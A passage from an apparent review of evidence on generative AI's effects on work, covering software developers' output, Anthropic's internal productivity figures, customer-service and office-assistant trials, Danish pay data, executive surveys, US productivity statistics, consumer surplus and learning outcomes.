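Neither study directly measures the quality of the finished software. *Vibe Coding* cites figures from Faros AI, another seller of engineering analytics, on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026, individual developers were still producing more, but review time, bugs per developer and failures per pull request had all grown several times faster than output. Without a comparison group, the figures cannot establish that AI was the cause. Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time* describes research in which developers released more software but worked longer hours and fixed more problems after release. If so, the number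 of releases overstates the benefit, because developers later spend some of the saved time on repairs.

### What Anthropic reports about its own staff

Anthropic has published some of the largest estimates, using its own data on how its employees use a tool it built. Its engineers also get new models before the public does, so their experience may be a better guide to what is possible than to what is typical.

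Anthropic's staff reported their 50% productivity gain in an August 2025 survey of 132 engineers and researchers (Anthropic, 2025), when the company's best models were Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. They said they used Claude in 59% of their work. They estimated that a year earlier they had used it in 28% of their work and that their productivity gain had been 20%. After the engineering department adopted Claude Code, merged pull requests (changes accepted into the company's code) per engineer per day rose by 67%, which Anthropic considers roughly consistent with the survey. But pull requests are one of the early stages at which Demirer and colleagues found large gains, so the agreement does not show that the company finished 50% more work.

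The respondents also estimated that 27% of their work with Claude would not have happened without it. That work included documentation, small tools and fixes for minor annoyances. Some people spent much more time on certain tasks with Claude, because they had to clean up its code or kept going with something they would otherwise have abandoned. Most used Claude constantly, but more than half said they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work.

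The figures in *When AI builds itself* are much higher. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged. State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents* (2026) traces how a widely shared post turned this figure into a claim about 80% of the engineers. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic calls this increase "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity and not quality.

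The company also polled 130 research staff in March 2026. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic believes the true gain was somewhat lower, partly because METR had shown that developers overestimate such gains.

One of Anthropic's examples comes closer to measuring whether the code achieved its purpose. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut a certain type of error in the company's API by a factor of a thousand. The supervising engineer estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. That is a guess, and probably nobody would have spent that long on it, but the fall in errors did improve the service.

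### How much more research is eight times the code?

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to work out what the eightfold figure implies for a researcher's total output. Other people at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion. Kwa starts with a standard economic formula:

research output = (amount of code)^β × (amount of other work)^(1 − β)

where β (beta) is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI. Kwa assumes that it was half, and that AI does not speed up anything else. Eight times the code then gives 8^0.5, or 2.83 times the research.

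The result barely changes with how easily code and other work can substitute for one another, and is between 2.56 and 3.07 for a wide range of assumptions. If they are hard to substitute, researchers must be coding extremely fast to produce eight times as much code, which leaves them much more time for everything else. If they are easy to substitute, researchers spend nearly all their time coding, so the same increase in code requires a smaller gain in speed.

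Kwa's estimate depends much more on whether a line of code is still worth as much as it used to be. If AI needs twice as many lines for the same function, the real increase in code is fourfold, and research output only doubles. Kwa finds some evidence for this in METR's 2025 trial, where developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. Researchers might also be writing code that is barely useful, or writing more because it has become fun. Kwa's examples are a colleague's project diagram and a whole statistical analysis that was reworked to check a single point. Allowing for such problems, Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5 times.

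This calculation estimates what researchers could produce, assuming they divide their time sensibly. Nobody has measured the research itself. Kwa thinks an elasticity of 0.5 or more is plausible at Anthropic, but Demirer and colleagues' results suggest that extra code is a poorer substitute for human effort than that. The two numbers come from different models, so they need not conflict, but both depend on how much work people still have to do after the code is written.

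Faster researchers would not speed up AI development by the same factor, because development also depends on computing power. In April 2026, Anthropic estimated that the effect on its overall progress was well short of a doubling. Kwa considers this compatible with the higher figure for researchers. Under one rough estimate of how much labour and computing power each contribute, making researchers 2.83 times as productive would speed up progress by a factor of 1.77.

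Anthropic has run into the same bottleneck as the firms in Chen and Stratton's data. As its staff produced more code, human review began to hold up the work. Claude now checks every proposed change before the company merges it. Anthropic ran this check on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of claude.ai. That would be a substantial improvement, but people or other checks would still have to find the rest. Outside engineering, employees now produce more ideas, tools and simulations than the company can pursue, so someone still has to decide which are worth finishing.

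## Do other workers produce more or better work?

Few jobs outside software have an equivalent of a passed test to show that a task is done. Customer service comes close because every conversation has a start and an end, some customers rate it, and those whose problem persists often contact the company again.

### Two studies of customer service

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond used a staggered roll-out to study a call-centre assistant based on an early GPT model. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour on average, according to *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026). The gain was 30% to 34% among new or less skilled agents and small among the most experienced. One likely reason is that the assistant passed on the best agents' habits to beginners.

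State of AI recommends citing the study for this mechanism but not for the size of the gain, because the model is so old. It also wrongly describes the study as randomised.

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised field trial at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba. For four weeks in January and February 2024, Alibaba gave an AI assistant to 2,895 of 5,940 agents who handled returns, refunds and similar problems on its shopping site Taobao. All the agents had been in the job for less than a year. The assistant, built on Alibaba's Qwen models, suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution. Agents could send the suggestion with one click, edit it or ignore it. Alibaba held the data, and two of the six researchers work there.

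| Measure | Average | Effect of having the assistant | Effect of using it in every chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to identify the problem | 36 seconds | −7.9% | −27.6% |
| Length of the chat | 466 seconds | −1.1% | −4.1% |
| Customer rating, from 1 to 5 | 3.46 | +0.04 | +0.18 |
| Share of ratings that were 1 or 2 | 35% | −1.2 points | −5.4 points |
| Customers back with the same problem within three days | 38% | No significant change | No significant change |

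The last two columns differ so much because agents used a suggestion in only about a fifth of their chats, and 18% of the agents with the assistant never used it.

The assistant's apparent benefit depends on the measure used. Ratings improved a little, but repeat contacts suggest that the assistant did not help agents solve more problems. On the call-centre study's measure, problems resolved per hour, the gain would be only about 1% if chats are 1.1% shorter, customers come back as often and agents handle the same number of chats at once.

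Ni and colleagues attribute the unchanged repeat contacts to Alibaba's rules, which limit what agents may offer and stayed the same during the trial. An agent can learn sooner that a customer wants a refund but still can't approve one that the rules forbid.

The researchers argue that the better ratings are valuable in themselves. Customers wrote shorter messages and uploaded fewer pictures, so getting help took them less effort. But customers rated only about 15% of chats, and Alibaba asks for the rating at the end of the chat, when a customer may not yet know whether a promised refund will arrive.

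### Did the assistant harm the best agents?

Ni and colleagues also divided the agents into fifths by their pre-trial ratings. The assistant raised ratings by 0.81 points in the lowest fifth and lowered them by 0.28 points in the highest. In the highest fifth, the share of customers who came back within three days also rose by 0.9 percentage points.

Agents at Alibaba handle several chats at once. When top agents used the assistant, they seemed to spend longer in other chats before returning to a customer, and they replied more slowly. The researchers suspect the tool disrupted a routine that worked well. They found little support for two other explanations: top agents received suggestions that matched the customer's problem about as often as other agents did, and they used them less.

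I would treat the size of these effects with caution.

Agents who score worst in one month usually do better the next, because bad luck was part of the low score, and the best scorers usually do worse. The control group should correct for this. But top agents' ratings fell by only 0.16 points with the assistant, so an estimated loss of 0.28 implies that similar agents without it improved by about 0.12, although one would expect their ratings to fall too. The two figures may weight agents differently, which could explain part of the discrepancy. The study also can't show how the assistant affects experienced agents, because its top agents were the best of a group of recent hires.

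### The same tool can help with one task and harm another

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* tested 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group on realistic tasks. *Harnessing Abundance* (2026) summarises the results. On 18 tasks that suited the AI, such as generating ideas and writing, consultants with AI completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work of over 40% higher quality. On a task beyond the AI's abilities, they were 19% less likely to reach the correct answer. The researchers call the limit of the AI's abilities a "jagged frontier" because AI can help with only one of two tasks that seem equally hard to a person.

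The experiment used a 2023 model, and newer models can do much more. But *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025) reports a similar split in a later trial with public-sector workers. Workers with AI scored 17% higher on a document task and finished it 34% faster. On a data task they scored 12% lower and were no faster, a harm that an employer measuring only the document task would have missed.

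In another experiment, with the industrial company Liebherr, employees searched for information, summarised texts and generated ideas. *The Value of GenAI in Knowledge Work*, from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT), reports that AI made many of these tasks much faster, while its effect on quality depended on the task. The weakest employees gained most. KIT's summary doesn't give the size of any of these effects.

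Both the Liebherr employees and the consultants produced more similar work when they used AI. Scoring each person's work separately doesn't show this loss of variety. If ten consultants each submit a better idea than before but all ten ideas are nearly the same, the client has less to choose from.

AI may also replace some of what colleagues contribute. In an experiment with 791 professionals at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble, individuals with AI performed as well as teams without it (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2025, *The Cybernetic Teammate*).

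### Work beyond a person's training

AI might also let people do work they could not do before. In *Task Expansion with Generative AI*, Brosch, Langer and colleagues tested this with 673 final-year IT apprentices at 12 German vocational schools. These apprenticeships follow a national curriculum, so the researchers could choose one task within it and two beyond it. They randomly assigned apprentices to have either a ChatGPT Pro account or no internet access. The Dieter Schwarz Foundation and the Dr. Hans Riegel Foundation funded the study.

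AI raised apprentices' scores on the two harder tasks by 26 to 31% of the maximum score. Part of this gain came from apprentices who would otherwise have submitted nothing. Scores rose most, by 44% of the maximum, on the task within the curriculum, so AI helped at least as much with work the apprentices had trained for. Apprentices who had used AI also did no worse when they answered questions about the material without it immediately afterwards.

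The comparison probably makes the gain look larger than it would be at work. The control group worked under examination conditions, but an employee without AI can normally use a search engine, read a manual or ask a colleague. A higher score also doesn't mean an employer could use the result, because an apprentice who goes from 25% to 53% of the points may still have configured a network that doesn't work.

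Cruces and colleagues asked whether AI narrows the gap between people with more and less education. Between September and November 2025, they recruited 1,174 adults in Argentina, aged 25 to 45. The less educated group had finished secondary school but completed less than half of any further degree. Each participant received an email from a fictional boss about a business problem, looked for the cause in several documents, and wrote a reply proposing a solution. About half, chosen at random, had an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The Inter-American Development Bank and the Canadian development funder IDRC supported the work.

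The researchers measured scores in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely scores varied among less educated people without AI. The assistant raised the scores of the less educated group by 1.242 and those of the more educated group by 0.834, so the gap between them shrank by about three-quarters:

0.548 + 0.834 − 1.242 = 0.140

The published figure is 0.139 because of rounding. In the chat records, more educated people gave the assistant more detailed instructions and organised their work with it better, which may explain why some of the gap remained.

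This is good evidence that AI can make up for missing education on a self-contained task. Many jobs also require knowledge that isn't in the documents, such as which heating engineer answers the phone. The study excluded such knowledge by design, so the gap might narrow less in a real workplace.

### Office assistants

Nobody routinely counts how many good briefings a civil servant writes, so most evaluations of AI office assistants rely on users' own reports. The UK government's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* gave 20,000 staff Copilot licences. Microsoft presents the result as 26 minutes saved per person per day, or nearly two weeks a year, but this figure comes from users' own estimates.

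The Department for Business and Trade, one of the participating departments, checked such estimates more closely in *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), which covers 1,000 licences between October and December 2024. About 70% of the licences went to volunteers. Staff kept a diary for a week, recording how long each task took with Copilot and how long they thought it would have taken without it. The department received 300 usable diaries.

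The department then corrected the savings by counting the time spent on a task as a loss if someone had not used Copilot's output, or had done the task only because they had Copilot. This reduced the average saving on brainstorming from 2.1 hours to 0.5, and turned a saving of 1.5 hours on generating images into a loss of 0.5. The correction may be too harsh, since a new task can be worth doing, but it shows how much the raw estimates depend on work that nobody would otherwise have done.

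The department also watched 11 people do set tasks, six with Copilot and five without. An analyst who did not know who had used Copilot scored the results from 1 to 5.

| Task | Corrected saving in diaries | Observed time, with and without Copilot | Accuracy, with and without Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising | 0.8 hours | 12:37 and 41:34 minutes | 4 and 2.5 |
| Writing emails | 0.2 hours | 7:30 and 7:43 minutes | 4.3 and 4 |
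| Analysing data | 0.6 hours | 25:01 and 20:33 minutes | 1.5 and 2.7 |
| Making slides | None | 10:47 and 18:30 minutes | 1.5 and 5 |

Eleven people are far too few for reliable averages, but other studies found similar patterns. The poor result for data analysis matches the public-sector trial. *Evaluation of Task Specific Productivity Improvements* (2024) describes an experiment with 63 employees of the manufacturer Trane Technologies, in which an assistant cut the time to write an email by 3.3% and the time to summarise a document by 69%. The department's observed times imply savings of about 3% and 70% on the same tasks.

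The department found no robust evidence that the saved time had raised productivity, and colleagues without licences had not noticed any improvement. But measuring productivity was not a key aim of the evaluation, so the department collected little data that could have shown a gain. Some staff said they spent the time on more demanding work, while others attended training or took a walk at lunchtime.

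Microsoft's usage data give another reason to doubt that the 26-minute daily saving applies to this department. The department's licence holders averaged 1.14 Copilot actions per working day, so each action would have had to save about 23 minutes. Staff elsewhere in government may have used Copilot more.

Other government evaluations also rely heavily on what users and managers perceive. Smith's *UK government trial finds Microsoft 365 Copilot boosts job satisfaction* describes a Department for Work and Pensions evaluation that covered 3,549 staff and reported gains in efficiency, job satisfaction and perceived quality. The Australian government's *Evaluation findings* reports that checking and editing offset some of the time saved. It also found that 61% of managers could not confidently recognise work produced with Copilot, which makes it hard for them to judge Copilot's effect on quality.

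The randomised Microsoft trial at 66 firms offers firmer evidence. Dillon and colleagues found that, besides spending less time on email, workers with Copilot seemed to finish documents somewhat faster, but their time in meetings did not change significantly. Workers can change how they answer email on their own but need everyone's agreement to shorten a meeting.

Collab365's *Study finds Copilot users spend about two fewer hours a week* reports that, according to a 2026 revision of the paper, Copilot users saved about two hours a week on email. They also worked less outside regular hours, but the researchers found no clear change in how many tasks they did. Some of the benefit may therefore have gone to the workers as free time, which an employer looking for extra output would not notice.

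### Who gains most, and why the results differ

The table compares the main studies. The latest experiment with a known date ended in November 2025, so the results may not apply to the newest models.

| Setting | Design | AI and period | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software firm, 5,172 support agents | Staggered roll-out | Early GPT model, 2020–21 | Issues resolved per hour | +15% |
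| Alibaba, 5,940 support agents | Field trial | Qwen, early 2024 | Ratings and repeat contacts | Ratings +0.04 points, repeat contacts unchanged |
| Boston Consulting Group, 758 consultants | Randomised, set tasks | GPT-4, 2023 | Quality and correct answers | Over 40% better on suitable tasks, 19% less likely to be correct on another |
| Procter & Gamble, 791 professionals | Field experiment | GPT-4 models, 2024 | Performance of individuals and teams | One person with AI matched a team without it |
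| Liebherr employees | Experiment with a control group | Not stated | Speed and quality | Faster on many tasks, mixed quality |
| Public-sector workers | Randomised, set tasks | Published in early 2025 | Quality scores | Documents +17%, data −12% |
| German schools, 673 IT apprentices | Randomised, set tasks | ChatGPT Pro, about 2025 | Share of maximum points | +26 to +44 points |
| Argentina, 1,174 adults | Randomised, online | GPT-4.1, late 2025 | Gap in scores by education | About 75% smaller |
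| 66 firms, 7,137 office workers | Field trial | Copilot, 2023–24 | Time spent on email | 1.3 to 1.4 hours less a week |
| UK trade department, 1,000 licences | Diaries and 11 observed sessions | Copilot, late 2024 | Time, accuracy and quality | Savings on most tasks, no robust evidence of higher productivity |
| Trane Technologies, 63 employees | Experiment, set tasks | Published in 2024 | Time per task | Emails 3.3% better, summaries 69% |

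Weaker or less experienced workers usually gain most when the AI can do much of the task itself. At Boston Consulting Group, for example, performance improved by about 43% among the weaker half of consultants and 17% among the stronger half. But the gap can narrow without the weaker workers becoming better at the job. *AI and jobs* suggests that much of the narrowing in simple writing tasks may come from people who submit the AI's text almost unchanged. In the Argentine experiment, people who relied heavily on the assistant scored well even when they put little effort into the task.

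The pattern can reverse when people have to judge which advice to follow. Cruces and colleagues describe a field experiment by Otis and colleagues that gave Kenyan entrepreneurs an AI business adviser. The adviser had no significant average effect on revenue or profit, but it helped businesses that had been doing well and hurt those that had been doing badly. An essay or email can be good because the AI wrote it well, but business advice helps only if it suits the business and the owner carries it out.

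Skill with AI matters separately from skill at the job. The German apprentices whose self-rated AI skills were above the median generally gained more, while their schooling before the apprenticeship made no consistent difference. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026), an experiment with university students, similarly found that gains depended on how well people used AI and not on their grades or prior knowledge. Employers may therefore learn more about who will benefit by watching people use the tool on their own tasks than by looking at their qualifications.

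## Do the gains reach firms, pay and the economy?

A worker who finishes one task faster may not produce more over the week. In the housing office, a tool that halves drafting time saves at most 5% of all staff hours if half the staff use it. The table uses invented figures to show how much of that 5% is left after each further step.

| Step | Assumption | What is left of the gain |
|---|---|---|
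| Letters for which those staff use the tool | Two in five | 2% |
| Freed time spent on more casework | Half | 1% |
| Extra casework the supervisor can approve | Half | 0.5% |

The office finishes 0.5% more work with a tool that makes drafting twice as fast. Supervisors play the same role here as code reviewers do in software. Clerks may still put the rest of the freed time to good use, for example by taking more care over difficult cases, but this doesn't increase the number of finished cases.

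### Danish workers' time and pay

In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) examined whether such gains in individual tasks carried through to workers' pay. They surveyed Danish workers in 11 occupations that chatbots can help with, including software developers, office clerks and teachers. In late 2023 and again in late 2024, they invited 115,000 people and received about 25,000 usable responses. The 2024 responses came from 7,000 workplaces. The researchers could link the answers to monthly records of pay and hours held by Statistics Denmark, the national statistics agency. Two centres at the University of Chicago funded the work. The study covered the chatbots of 2023 and 2024, mainly ChatGPT.

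Users reported saving 6 to 7% of their working time on days when they used a chatbot. But the typical user used one only every third or fourth day, and the average saving across all working hours was 2.8%. This average ranged from 6.8% for marketing staff whose employers encouraged chatbots to 0.6% for teachers whose schools did not. About 80% of users spent the saved time on other tasks, and fewer than 10% took longer breaks or more leisure.

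Chatbot users earned about 7% more than similar colleagues who did not use chatbots, but this gap already existed before ChatGPT. The researchers therefore compared how the two groups' pay changed after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They found no effect on pay or recorded hours up to June 2024, and could rule out average effects larger than 1%.

Their estimate that only 3 to 7% of the time saved reached pay comes from the survey. When asked whether chatbots had affected their earnings, 97% of workers said no. The researchers compared the answers with the time savings that the same people reported. They advise caution, because the payroll data are not precise enough to check the result:

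effect on pay = time saved × share that reaches pay

If chatbots save workers 2.8% of their time and 7% of that gain reaches pay, pay rises by 0.2%, which is far too little to detect. Humlum and Vestergaard also cite research by Balke and Lamadon on Swedish workers, in which about 26% of a change in a worker's own productivity reached pay. At that rate, Danish chatbot users' pay would have risen by 0.7%, still below the 1% limit. The payroll records are therefore good evidence that workers did not receive the whole gain, but workers may have received a normal share of a small gain.

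The March 2026 update, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), extends the payroll data to December 2024. It again finds no effect on pay or hours, though it can now rule out only effects above 2%. Its main text no longer gives the earlier figures of 2.8% and 3 to 7%. The researchers found no effect on pay even among people who used chatbots daily or reported saving more than an hour a day. Total hours also changed no differently at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at other workplaces.

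Chatbot users became more likely to change occupation. The earnings of users who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than the earnings of other employed Danes. This gap doesn't measure the effect of chatbots on earnings, because people often change occupation to earn more, and most of the comparison group did not change occupation.

Comparing users with non-users also misses any change that affects everyone's pay. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (Chen, Kane and colleagues, 2025) instead compares whole occupations in the United States. After ChatGPT's release, earnings rose in the occupations whose tasks language models can do best. This method can pick up benefits that spread to non-users, but its estimate of AI's effect can also include the effects of other changes in those occupations.

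### What executives report

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports surveys of nearly 6,000 executives, who can see sales and staffing across a whole firm. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, the Bank of England, Germany's Bundesbank and Macquarie University ran the surveys in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Britain's Economic and Social Research Council, the Smith Richardson Foundation and Stanford Impact Labs provided funding.

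About 69% of the firms used some form of AI, including robotics and older kinds of machine learning. Yet 89% of executives said AI had not changed sales per employee over the past three years. The average reported gain was 0.29%, or about 0.1% a year.

That average is approximate. Executives chose from five bands, and the researchers counted every gain below 5% as 2.5% and every larger gain as 7.5%. An executive whose firm had gained half a percent could reasonably have chosen "no impact" or the band counted as 2.5%.

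The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, and by 2.3% in the United States. They expected output to rise by 0.8% and employment to fall by 0.7%, so about half of the 1.4% would come from employing fewer people. Executives in these surveys have predicted their firms' total sales and employment fairly well, but nobody has yet shown that they can predict how much of a change will be due to AI.

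Another survey found much larger gains. In *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) used answers from nearly 750 executives in a panel that Duke University runs with the Federal Reserve Banks of Atlanta and Richmond. According to their *AI Survey Appendix*, executives credited AI investment with an average productivity gain of 1.8% in 2025 and expected 3.0% in 2026. Meyer, an economist at the Atlanta Fed, worked on both studies, so the gap is unlikely to reflect a disagreement between separate groups of researchers. The two surveys covered different firms and asked different questions, and both relied on executives' guesses about how their firms would have done without AI. Planned spending on AI for 2026 was also very uneven, with a median of $35,000 per firm and a mean of $8.3 million.

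### American productivity figures

National statistics measure productivity without relying on anyone's opinion of AI. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports that output per hour in American business outside farming grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest in six years. That is how much it would grow if the quarter's pace lasted a year, so the actual rise over the three months was about 1.2%.

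The first estimate, published five weeks earlier, was 3.6%, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). Growth over the whole year is a better guide, and the revision raised it only from 2.1% to 2.4%. Since one quarter grew at 4.9%, the other three must have averaged about 1.6%.

Since late 2019, productivity has grown by 2.3% a year. That is much faster than the 1.5% of the previous business cycle, from 2007 to 2019, but barely above the average of 2.2% since 1947. Revisions can change even these long averages. In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered its estimates of hours worked in 2024 and 2025. The revision and another quarter of growth raised the average since 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2% a year. That increase is about twice the yearly gain that executives in *Firm Data on AI* attribute to AI.

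The main argument for crediting AI with faster productivity growth is timing. Productivity has grown about one percentage point a year faster since early 2023 than it did from 2005 to 2022, and chatbots spread in the same period. The survey by Bick, Blandin and Deming gives a rough idea of how much AI could have contributed. By mid-2026, American workers said generative AI saved them 2.2% of all work hours. If they were right, and every saved hour produced as much as an ordinary one, output per hour would be about 2.2% higher. Over three and a half years, that is 0.6 points a year, or more than half of the acceleration. If only half of the saved time became output, AI would account for 0.3 points a year. The executives' figure implies only 0.1 points a year.

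GDP growth from building AI also has to be separated from growth from using it. American GDP grew at an annual rate of 3.4% in the third quarter of 2026, and Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, reports that investment in computers and related equipment grew at a rate of 37.4%. Building a data centre adds to GDP, apart from the imported parts, even if nobody ever works faster because of it. The Standard's *US third quarter productivity rises at fastest pace in two years* linked a similarly strong quarter in 2025 to heavy investment in AI, but the two happening together does not show that AI made workers more productive.

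The gains are also concentrated in certain industries. Productivity in American manufacturing fell at an annual rate of 0.5% in the third quarter of 2026 and has grown by only 0.3% a year since late 2019, so the overall improvement came from elsewhere. In Britain, executives in information and communications credited AI with a gain of 0.8% over three years, and those in professional and scientific firms with 0.5%. People in these industries do much of their work on computers, so gains there are consistent with AI being responsible. A stronger test would be whether productivity growth sped up most in the industries that use AI most, because some of them were already improving quickly before chatbots.

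American workers have received little of the recent growth. Hourly pay rose by 0.7% after inflation in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while productivity rose by 2.4%. Workers' share of business output fell to 52.7%, the lowest since the series began in 1947. These figures cannot show whether AI is a cause.

### The case that the gains are small

Nearly all the Danish workers reported no effect on their pay, and nearly nine in ten executives reported no effect on productivity, even though workers who like a tool and executives who paid for it have reasons to overstate its benefits. The small reported effects are compatible with the large effects in trials, because researchers have mostly run trials in jobs that suit AI. Danish teachers, accountants and financial advisers reported about half the time savings of workers in occupations that trials had covered, such as customer support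 and software development.

Some economists expect the gains to stay small. Yotzov and colleagues cite Acemoglu's forecast that AI will raise total factor productivity (output relative to both labour and capital) by at most 0.66% over ten years. They contrast it with Briggs and Kodnani's forecast that AI will add 1.5 percentage points a year to growth in output per hour, which is close to Anthropic's projection of 1.8. Although the two forecasts use different measures, the second is more than 20 times the first over a decade. *AI Productivity and Labor* (2026), a literature review, notes that research on the whole economy still relies mostly on economic models because there are few data on actual output.

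The weakness of this case is that its evidence is old. The Danish pay data end in 2024, and the executives answered before agents were common in most firms. Evidence from occasional chatbot use is a poor guide to the effects of systems that work alone for hours.

### The case that the gains are delayed

The economists Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson argue that a major new technology can lower measured productivity before raising it, a pattern they call the productivity J-curve. Firms first have to train people and reorganise work. Statistics include the hours this takes, but mostly do not count the resulting skills and procedures as output.

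Suppose the housing office's 100 staff answer 1,000 letters a day. Five of them then spend a year setting up an AI tool and rewriting the office's procedures instead of answering letters. The other 95 answer 950 letters a day, so output per person across the office falls by 5%. The next year, all 100 answer letters again, 11 each a day, so output is 10% higher than at the start. Anyone who evaluated the tool after the first year would have recorded a loss.

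The Danish survey offers some evidence of such reorganisation. About 26% of the new AI-related tasks that workers described involved fitting chatbots into the workplace, such as writing rules for their use. In workplaces that encouraged chatbot use, provided their own chatbots and trained staff, 28% of workers used them daily, compared with 7% in workplaces that did none of these things. Computers offer a precedent for delayed gains. Robert Solow observed in 1987 that they were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and a productivity boom followed in the 1990s.

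However, people who predict gains without setting a date can explain away any disappointing figure. Some of the new work may also be permanent. Another 35% of the new AI-related tasks involved checking what AI had produced or dealing with ethics and compliance. About 10% of the teachers who had never used a chatbot reported new work because of AI, mostly from monitoring and responding to their students' use of it. A teacher who looks for AI-written homework this year will probably have to do so next year as well.

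### The case that the statistics miss the gains

National accounts mainly record what people pay for. *AI Productivity and Labor* cites an argument by Coyle and Poquiz that these accounts may understate AI's contribution when it improves quality or saves time. For example, a count of the housing office's letters would not show that they had become clearer.

The accounts miss even more of what people do with AI at home. Suppose a tenant would pay $20 a month for a chatbot that explains the lease, but uses a free one. The tenant gains $20 a month that GDP leaves out. Economists call this gain consumer surplus, which is the most people would pay for something minus what they do pay. It matters a great deal for chatbots because 73% of messages on personal ChatGPT accounts in June 2025 had nothing to do with work. Even a large benefit from those conversations would not appear in payroll records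 or company sales.

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, estimated the surplus with a choice experiment. They asked American users of generative AI whether they would give up all such tools for a month in exchange for a sum of money. Each person received one offer, chosen at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. The researchers then fitted a curve to the answers:

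share who accept an offer of p dollars = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(α + β × ln p))

The data determine α and β. The median value is the offer that half of users would accept. The mean is the area under the curve of refusals between $0 and $500. Multiplying the mean by the number of users and by 12 months gives the yearly total.

| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean value per user per month | $98.00 | $124.50 |
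| Median value per user per month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| American adult users | 98.8 million | 115.3 million |
| Total per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

The paper also gives the 2025 median as $2.27 in some places. By July 2026 the total had reached $183 billion, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*. The value per user had fallen slightly since March, so the increase in the total since then came from new users.

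The typical user would give up AI for a month for about the price of a sandwich, but a minority of users accounts for most of the total. About 12% refused even $500. If the calculation counts each of them at $500, they contribute $60 of the $124.50 mean.

The total could be too low or too high. The $500 cap lowers it, because some people might refuse much more. But the offers were hypothetical. People also tend to demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it, so the experiment probably gives a higher figure than asking what they would pay. Almost half of the respondents used AI for work, and some of them may value it because it helps them earn money. GDP already includes those earnings, so adding the whole surplus to GDP would count that part twice.

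Taken at face value, the $67 billion increase in the surplus between July 2025 and July 2026 equals about 0.2% of American GDP, which is a little over $30 trillion a year. That is a substantial benefit from products that many people use for free, but it is far smaller than some forecasts of AI's effect on growth.

### Data that would separate the three explanations

The most useful new data would be company accounts. Humlum and Vestergaard had financial data on firms only up to 2022, so they could not test whether workplaces that adopted chatbots later produced more per employee. With later accounts, researchers could compare early and late adopters that had been growing at the same rate. If the gains are only delayed, early adopters should be producing more per employee than late adopters after a few years, especially if they trained their staff. If no gap appears by 2028 or so, the case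 that the gains are small becomes much stronger.

Time records could show whether the new work is an upfront investment or an ongoing burden. Hours spent setting up AI should fall as a firm gets used to it, while hours spent checking its output may not. Yotzov and colleagues plan to repeat their survey twice a year, so by early 2029 they can compare the expected 1.4% with what executives then report.

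To find out what the statistics miss, researchers could pay people to give up AI for a month, check that they did, and measure its value separately for work and private life. They would also need to measure the quality of public services, for example by how many days a tenant waits for a repair.

Repeating the Danish study with workers who use agents would also help, because larger time savings are easier to trace. If agents saved 10% of working time and 26% of that gain went to workers as pay, earnings would rise by 2.6%, which is large enough to detect in the payroll records.

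## Do students and trainees learn more?

Pay and productivity data measure what people produce with AI. Teachers and trainers also want people to be able to do more on their own, and AI can improve people's work without improving their skills. For example, Kazemitabaar and colleagues studied 69 beginners aged 10 to 17 who learned Python over ten sessions, some of them with a code-writing model. Those with the model did far better than the others during the sessions. On a test without the model immediately afterwards, they averaged 61.3% and the others 62.9%, according to a summary in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026).

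Sometimes only the finished work matters, and a housing clerk who always has a chatbot may never need to write a letter alone. But a trainee has to know tenancy law well enough to notice the chatbot's mistakes. Learning is also one of the most common reasons to use a chatbot, and about a tenth of ChatGPT messages are requests for tutoring or teaching.

### How a trial can measure learning

To measure learning, researchers have to take the tool away before the test. A test on the same day may mostly measure short-term recall, so a later test is better evidence. Researchers also need a comparison group that spends the same time on the same material with ordinary teaching. If only the AI group gets extra lessons, those lessons may explain its gain.

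In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), Google and the learning platform Eedi randomly assigned 165 pupils at five UK schools to receive either pre-written hints or live tutoring. The tutor was either a person or a Google model supervised by a person. This design can test whether tutoring works better than hints, but not whether it works better than an ordinary lesson.

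Tests have different scales, so researchers usually express the result in standard deviations:

effect size = (average score with AI access − average score without it) ÷ standard deviation of scores

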